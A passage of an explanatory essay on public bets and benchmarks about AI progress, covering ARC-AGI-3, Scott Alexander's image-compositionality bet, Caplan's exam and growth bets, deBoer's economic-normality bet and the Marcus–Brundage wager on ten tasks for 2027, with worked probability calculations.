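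ARC Prize's other statements from that spring are harder to reconcile with this caution. When it published the data on human players in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize can consistently hold that a system must pass the games to count as AGI and that passing them isn't enough. But if the gap between people and machines was strong evidence against AGI, closing it should make AGI look much closer.

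ARC Prize also made a more specific prediction before launch, which turned out to be wrong. It expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, since a machine that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize itself reported that the prediction had failed. It found that brute-force programs still waste moves, but once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

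The comparison may slightly favor Astra, because ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, not for using fewer moves. But the human baseline excluded everyone who failed to complete the level, and the models weren't told how ARC Prize would score them either.

Astra's result also counts against the claim that AI reasoning depends on knowing the subject, since ARC Prize had designed the hidden games to be unfamiliar. Chollet could reply, as he did after o3's success, that Astra contains the new ideas he thought were missing. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, which the April report had identified as a way to inflate scores. ARC Prize did not suggest this had happened, and described the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

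Gary Marcus saw the result as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world, which represent objects and rules explicitly. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of two colored parts. When another harness let it run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). An optimist could answer that, as far as outsiders know, nobody had to build a separate symbolic system, because the model came up with the notation itself. Marcus also predicted in the post that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, which is a more testable claim.

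### Chollet's forecast and the next test

Chollet did not accept that Astra had achieved AGI, but the result changed his forecast. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and that he now expected AGI sooner.

He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this condition has been met, because someone might always think of another task. But the time each version lasts is relevant evidence, and it has been falling. Models took about five years to pass 85% on the original puzzles, less than fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter.

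ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 is still far simpler than the real world because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Neither seems likely to be easy for an ordinary person. If ARC Prize goes in that direction because it can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but defeat AI, Chollet's condition for AGI will be nearly met.

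## Scott Alexander's bet that image generators would follow complex prompts

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter who goes by Vitor agreed to test an image generator with five prompts, betting $100 on the result. This test was much simpler than the ARC tests, which took a well-funded organization years to build.

They disagreed about compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole sentence means from its parts and how they fit together. For an image generator, this largely means matching each property to the right object. One of their prompts was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". A generator that treats this prompt as a loose list of words can include an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it loses the information about who wears the lipstick. It may well put the lipstick on the astronaut, because people wear lipstick far more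 often than foxes do. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, did this in some of its attempts, and in another it merged the astronaut and the fox into one creature.

### The exchange with Vitor

Alexander had been trying to get DALL-E 2 to make stained-glass designs. He wrote that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of its mistakes, and that he expected such problems to disappear within months. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to him, meaning as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. He offered to bet on it.

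In *My Bet*, Alexander explained why he accepted the bet. Gary Marcus had published lists of simple prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly. Alexander tried them on a newer version of GPT-3, which correctly answered five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed and about four and a half of the six GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand. He granted that GPT models might still lack something essential, but thought these examples could not show it, since the next model kept getting them right. He expected a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but "basically no different" to solve the image problems within a year or two.

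The five prompts asked for:

- **Raven:** a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven perched on her shoulder and carrying a key in its mouth.
- **Cat:** an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
- **Llama:** digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
- **Fox:** the astronaut and the fox in lipstick.
- **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

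On June 1, 2025, Alexander could choose the best image generator available, and it would make ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

### A bell, a ball and some lipstick

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed. Google had not released Imagen, but an employee got permission to run the prompts. Because Imagen would not draw people, Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted the cat, llama and farmer prompts as successes, though he accepted the robot as a farmer mainly because it wore a hat.

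Vitor and many other readers disagreed. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, offered to have his raters judge the pictures. Nine out of ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the "bell" looked to some like a globe and its point of attachment was unclear. None of the raters saw a farmer or a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

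Counting even the cat prompt as a pass was generous. When raters guessed the prompt from one of the cat pictures, they placed the robot on a stage or a countertop, not in a factory. Some raters also noticed that the prompt was ambiguous, since the man could be the one wearing the hat.

In *Open Thread 245*, Alexander withdrew his claim and apologized to "Vitor and others". In 2025, Vitor complained that Alexander had declared the bet over without asking him, and said he had never received an apology. He also denied agreeing to the robots, although Alexander says they both did.

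Chen's team judged again in January 2024 to settle a forecasting question about whether any generator had passed by the end of 2023. Midjourney failed on all 50 images. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer and came close on the fox. In one image the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but some people thought the red thing at its mouth looked like a cherry or a tongue.

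If the raters had accepted either image, Alexander would have won. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win at 62%. They were furious, and one asked, "Are you kidding me?" The forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%. Forecasters on this question had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the generators would get.

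By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had probably passed. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored it at four out of five. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that month three out of five, which would also have been enough to pass. He couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try on June 1, 2025. The color of the basketball was debatable, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. He agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and Vitor conceded.

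| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 images | Fail | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | Pass | 9 of 10 images | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Pass | Raters split | 0 of 10 images | Pass | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 images | Fail | Pass |
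| Farmer | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 images | Pass | Pass |
| **Prompts passed** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

### What ten attempts do to the odds

The rule that one good image in ten was enough helped Alexander a great deal. If a generator gets a prompt right with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p at 20%, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A generator that is wrong four times out of five will therefore usually pass. The next table assumes that all five prompts are equally hard and compares the bet's rule with a stricter one that allows a single image per prompt:

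| Chance that one image is right | At least one right in ten | Wins the bet | Wins with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The prompts varied in difficulty. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right (22%), but it lost because nine of those were pictures of the cat. If the successes had been spread evenly across the prompts, it would almost certainly have won.

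The rule also weakened the bet as a test of compositionality. A generator that drew everything else correctly but put the lipstick on the fox or the astronaut at random would have a 99.9% chance of putting it on the fox in at least one of ten pictures. One Surge AI rater saw something close to this in DALL-E 2's pictures, where the lipstick was sometimes on the fox and sometimes on the astronaut.

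GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts that the terms allowed, so its result was much better evidence than they required. A generator that got such images right 55% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting five in a row. Alexander later agreed with the judges' decision to reject the earlier generators, which he said were partly succeeding by coincidence.

### Marcus's objection

Marcus had criticized the bet from the start. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he objected that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question, that five prompts were too few, and that Alexander had tried several generators and featured the best result. He preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item benchmark in which a system must match pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a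 lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models its creators had tested did much better than chance. In a reply that Marcus added to the essay, Alexander stood by his claim that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence", but agreed that one can conclude little from five examples.

After GPT-4o's success, Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won under the bet's terms and that image generators had improved, but he objected to how Alexander interpreted the win. The first sentence of Alexander's post said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus argued that drawing five particular scenes was a much smaller achievement.

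He gave two main reasons. First, the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, or a company could have hired people to produce similar examples. Training on either would fix the known failures without giving the model a general ability. Second, even without contamination, a correct picture doesn't reveal how the model produced it, so success on a few prompts may not carry over to others.

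Marcus backed this up with new failures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its own pictures when he asked it to find their mistakes. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in LLMs, and invited Alexander to bet on it.

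### How good is the objection?

Memorization of the five prompts is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's success. Alexander told readers that it did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, which has the same structure as the fox prompt, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. It also succeeded when Marcus asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. These informal checks can't rule out training on many similar scenes, but a model that can draw new scenes after such training has done more than memorize the five prompts. Gwern could have prevented most of this argument by keeping a few extra prompts secret until the deadline.

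Marcus has a stronger case about mastery, and Alexander supplied some of the evidence himself. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The result came close but didn't fully match the prompt.

Alexander compared an image generator that fails on a complex prompt to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it. He thought the problem would go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. In his view, understanding is just pattern matching that is deep enough, so AI differs from people in degree, not in kind.

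Failures on long prompts don't settle that question. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, it will draw a scene with five details perfectly 59% of the time, but a scene with ten only 35% of the time. Marcus's stage has five characters, each with something odd about it, so a model could often fail on it while getting most individual details right. His prompt also contradicts very strong patterns in the model's training pictures, where nearly every dog has four legs. Difficulty departing from those patterns may be a different weakness from misreading the sentence.

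The bet also gave only limited support to Alexander's view that larger models would be enough. He had predicted that DALL-E 2's successor would solve these problems, but DALL-E 3 passed only two of the five prompts. DALL-E 2 started with random noise and gradually turned it into a picture, while GPT-4o reportedly builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. A skeptic could say that the new method mattered more than size. Still, GPT-4o came from the same broad approach of training large neural networks on data, and it arrived long before anyone had built the general intelligence that "AI-complete" implies.

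### Vitor's view

Vitor took a more modest view of the bet than Alexander or Marcus did. When Marcus questioned his credentials in 2022, Vitor replied that the bet was never meant to settle the question scientifically. He saw it as a way to state an intuition in a form that could be proved wrong, and to make it harder to change the standard afterward. Soon after agreeing to the terms, he realized that taking the best of ten images made the task too easy, but he didn't think that entitled him to back out.

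In 2025 he said the bet's terms had pointed in the right direction but the examples were "a bit too easy". He also said he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and noted that he would have won with a two-year deadline, which is true by Surge AI's ratings. Alexander's timing was off as well, since he had expected the problems to go away within months.

Vitor still thought he had identified one of the main weaknesses of current AI, and gave an example from programming. He had asked Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes clearly, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and didn't run. Vitor saw this as the same problem with following several requirements at once, in an area where developers had not yet trained it away.

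### The prediction for 2027

Image generators have since handled harder scenes than those in the bet. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture that OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 made from a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Every rider was in the right place, although the astronaut had toes that could grip. In 2022, DALL-E 2 couldn't distinguish a horse riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse, a failure Marcus used to show the model's limits.

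The picture is weak evidence against Marcus's prediction that a person looking for failures would find them easily. Somebody chose to share it, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Its parts are also well known, since a pelican on a bicycle is Willison's long-running test. Only a search for failures can test the prediction.

The prediction is also too vague to be a fair bet. Marcus didn't say how long a prompt could be, how many attempts the model would get or how quickly a critic would have to find a failure. Without a limit on length, he could keep adding details until any model, or a human illustrator, made a mistake. A better version would give critics an hour to write new prompts and count only failures on prompts that a competent illustrator could draw correctly. Marcus and Alexander have until the end of 2027 to agree on terms like these.

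## From exam papers to the economy: Bryan Caplan, Freddie deBoer and bets on economic change

Scott Alexander's image bet took three years to settle. The economist Bryan Caplan made a six-year bet against AI in January 2023, and by March he thought he would probably lose it.

Caplan's friends had been telling him that ChatGPT was a marvel. One of them, the economist Alex Tabarrok, said that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were showing only its best output.

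Caplan gave broader reasons for doubt in *AI Bet!*, where he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and compared the excitement about AI to "a mass hysteria". One reader replied that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious. Matthew Barnett recounts in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized Caplan's reaction to the D, comparing him to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten.

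### Five A's out of six

Barnett, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, offered Caplan a bet, and they agreed on these terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
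- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an older one.

Barnett paid his $500 in advance and let Caplan, his opponent, do the grading, though Caplan had a reputation to protect after winning 24 public bets in a row.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Barnett gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and graded its answers at 66, when 60 was enough for an A. A reader of Caplan's blog ran the exam again, and Caplan graded those answers at 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. The scores differed more by section than in total. Barnett awarded 49 of the 60 points for true-or-false questions and 17 of the 40 for short answers, while Caplan awarded 41 and 32. GPT-4 also answered one question differently, calling a statement about credit markets true in one run and false in the other. Because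 the results of a single exam were this noisy, it made sense to require A's on five of six exams.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam has an independent 50% chance of an A, Barnett's chance of getting the five A's in six he needed to win is 7/64, or about 11%. After seeing the result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, "via luck". That leaves Barnett with 85–90%, which corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. The implied odds on Barnett had gone from about 1 to 8 to about 7 to 1 in three months.

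### A new exam

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 got the A because it had trained on the questions and suggested answers he had posted on his blog. Friends who knew the technology told him it had not. He checked anyway, using the first midterm from a course he had never taught before, so that no earlier version could have leaked.

GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, comparing himself to doubting Thomas. He had already admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me".

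The new exam is good evidence that GPT-4 was not relying on memorized answers. What else the exam measured is less clear, because some questions were about Caplan's own views. GPT-4 lost five of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly for not saying that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. Readers complained that Caplan was deducting points for disagreeing with him, and one wondered whether future models would do well by learning to flatter the grader.

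Neither man appears to have formally settled the bet. Caplan wrote in July 2023 that Barnett "seems likely to beat me", and in early 2025 traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a list of markets on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of the six-exam session or a payment. Caplan has little reason to hurry, because inflation keeps reducing the value of what he would have to repay.

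Caplan did not extend his concession to the economy. One of the first commenters on the original bet said that exams have little to do with the skills people need at work, and a skeptic can accept GPT-4's A and still doubt that AI will change much outside the classroom. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan agreed that AI had developed much faster than most people expected but scoffed at the idea that it could cause human extinction. Economic statistics are a more natural test for these skeptics than another exam.

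### deBoer's offer

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain basically "normal" for three years. Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer explaining that he chose economic data because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable". He argued that terms such as AGI have no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts as reaching them indefinitely. He also argued that if AI is about to transform everything, the change should show up in jobs, wages and output.

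He listed 17 conditions, reprinted in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, and all of them had to be true on February 14, 2029, for him to win. Manifold is a prediction site where people trade with play money. A separate page, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, gives the traders' odds on each condition:

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
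| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has grown no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three | 78% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
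| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down no more than 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down no more than 45% | 85% |
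| The median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down no more than 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school diploma | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income is down no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

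Every extra condition gave deBoer another way to lose. If the 17 conditions were independent, his chance of winning would be the product of the figures in the table, which is only 8%. But they are far from independent, because a slump that pushed unemployment past 18% would probably also reduce stock prices, output and office jobs. Since conditions would tend to fail together, his chance is probably higher than 8%, but it can't be higher than 71%, the figure for his least likely condition.

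The traders put the chance that all 17 conditions would hold at 60%, and Kling independently guessed about the same. If both market figures are right, deBoer had a 29% chance of losing on the occupation condition and only an 11% chance of losing solely on other conditions. The markets are thin, though, and some traders thought the other conditions were almost certain to hold.

The occupation condition is also the least carefully worded. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 23 broad groups and about 800 narrow occupations, and deBoer did not say which he meant. Suppose any one category has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years. With 23 independent categories, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%, but with 800 it is 55%. Under the narrow reading, deBoer could lose because half of translators' jobs disappeared, even if the rest of the economy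 did not change. Readers on his site spotted the problem and suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs.

Most of the other thresholds allow very large changes. Output could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking the GDP condition, although the productivity condition would probably fail first. Unemployment could reach 17% and deBoer would still count the economy as normal. In a comment on Kling's post, he explained that unemployment had hit 15% during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe would not break.

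That difficulty weakens his argument for using economic data. People may agree on the unemployment rate but disagree about its cause. If a financial crisis pushed it to 19%, Alexander would win without learning anything about AI. deBoer had similar doubts about existing figures. According to a summary of an interview in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he was wary of data showing that American productivity had grown 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its recent average, and noted that companies have reasons to blame AI for job cuts.

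### Alexander's reply

Alexander turned down the three-year bet but offered the same bet for 2036. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few years more. TBPN reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two do not seem to have agreed on a date since.

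deBoer had some reason for his suspicion, since Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with a much faster timeline. But the numbers Alexander published in June, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, fit his reply. He defined AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He then estimated how long it would take AI to go from being able to do those jobs to actually doing half of them, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten.

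For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029, it would have to arrive early and spread very fast. Multiplying Alexander's two 25% figures gives about 6%, which is probably too high, because three years from 2027 is past the deadline. Ignoring the chance that the bet's conditions fail for other reasons, Alexander should have given deBoer about a 94% chance of winning. If deBoer put his own chance at 99%, a win would favor his view over Alexander's by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, making it as uninformative as David Levy's win at chess in 1978.

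deBoer would have learned more by challenging someone else. That same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believed that should have been glad to take the bet. Kling, for his part, thought deBoer would probably win over three years but that many or all of his limits would fall within six or eight.

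### Bets on growth

Other skeptics have found opponents by allowing more time or offering better odds. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another bet between Caplan and Barnett, made in July 2023 when the exam bet was going badly for Caplan, on whether world output would jump 30% in one year. Barnett argued that companies can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children, so the workforce could expand enormously. Caplan answered that bottlenecks, above all political ones, would hold growth back. He asked how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits, although the bet required only a 30% rise.

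Caplan made a similar bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was unsure whether for better or worse, so he wins if world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, according to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

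The largest stakes are in a bet that the economist Benjamin Moll arranged on X in August 2026. He and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on growth in the United States. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Bet | The optimists win if | Deadline | Optimists' stake | Skeptics' stake | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
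| Caplan–Barnett | World output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak in one year | January 1, 2043 | $500 in stocks | $2,000 in stocks | 20% |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
| Moll and Ho against MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | US output per person is 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

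Moll's group wrote the most precise terms. They named the government data series, said which estimate to use if the result is close, and agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. They also excluded growth that only recovers from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later. That growth of almost 18% doesn't count, because output has to reach 115.

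Caplan and Karnofsky instead rely on Caplan's judgment of whether it is "plausible" that output crossed one of the lines. He has promised to include production that official statistics might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. This protects Karnofsky from losing because of how national accounts measure output, but it gives up the fixed statistic that attracted deBoer to economic data.

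Tabarrok wrote about Moll's bet in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He thought neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll.

### One number for two disagreements

Economic measures avoid the main problems of the exam bet. A company can't train a model on the GDP of 2033 the way it can on old midterms, and the result doesn't depend on a professor's taste. If output per person rose 15% in a year without a war or a rebound to explain it, very few people would still call AI overrated.

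A win for the skeptics would be much harder to interpret. Output per person in the United States grew about 2% a year over the twentieth century. If it grew 14% a year from 2027 through 2033, Americans would become two and a half times as rich, and Moll and Ho would still win. Karnofsky would lose even if world output grew 6% a year for twenty years, because output would only slightly more than triple.

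Growth also depends on much more than what AI can do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found that standard growth models often predict explosive growth once AI can replace people at most or all tasks, but that regulation could prevent it. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the two participants disagreed about the chance of explosive growth even if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, with one putting it at 65% and the other at 10–20%.

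A bet on growth can therefore hide a disagreement about AI. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, are considering Moll's bet. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by the early 2030s, but only a 20% chance that such AI would bring 15% growth in time, because companies and regulators move slowly. Ben thinks such AI has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 60% chance of producing that growth if it does. If neither expects explosive growth without it, both give the optimists a 12% chance and would side with Moll. They could both win in 2034 and still disagree about how capable AI had become, so they would need a second bet on what AI can do to settle that.

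## Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's ten tasks for 2027

On December 30, 2024, the skeptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about AI's capabilities by the end of 2027, not its effects on jobs or growth. Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier after six years there, expected fast progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks, which range from following the plot of a film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

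### The offers to Elon Musk

Marcus had been looking for an opponent since May 2022, when Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He argued that deep learning handles common situations well, because it has plenty of data about them, but handles rare ones badly. His example was a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. He thought AGI would need other techniques as well as deep learning, and that seven years might be too short to invent them and get them all working together.

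The letter listed five things that Marcus said AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of them. Marcus offered $100,000, and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it. Other experts raised the total to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil, but Musk did not respond.

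In 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk did not take this bet either, and his staff did not answer when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

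Marcus would almost certainly have won. As he interpreted Musk's forecast, he needed to point to only one kind of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed. Even in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the standard setup.

### The terms

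For the new bet, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, combined tasks from the 2022 letter with others that Marcus had listed in reply to Musk in 2024:

| | What AI must be able to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its characters and plot | 2022 and 2024 |
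| 2 | Answer questions about a new mainstream novel, including about things the text only implies | 2022 |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | 2024 |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert | 2022 |
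| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | 2022 |

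A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The judges have "broad discretion", may consult anyone they like and can take months. Under the terms, they should decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has tried, if the judges think it could have succeeded.

Developers can't use a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks. They can adapt a system to a task, since people also need practice before they can write a good screenplay, but they can't build one for that task alone.

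Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. This agreement makes it harder for Marcus to decide after losing that the test was too easy, as the Winograd organizers did.

The terms do not directly test Marcus's claim about deep learning because they allow any kind of AI. A language model that uses a proof checker or a database of court cases could count toward the eight tasks Brundage needs to win, and Marcus could reasonably describe it as the mixture of tools he had recommended.

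### What the odds imply

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

Marcus and Brundage later added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The note is right, because Marcus's acceptance shows only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%. His estimate could have been 2% or 80%.

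They also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. This makes losing less painful but doesn't change the break-even point. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400, still a ratio of 10 to 1.

Unlike most challenges from skeptics, this one includes a very confident prediction from the optimist, so a failure would be informative as well as a success. If Brundage gave himself a 91% chance and Marcus gave him 10%, a failure is ten times as probable on Marcus's estimate as on Brundage's, and a success is about nine times as probable on Brundage's estimate as on Marcus's.

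### From ordinary skills to prizes

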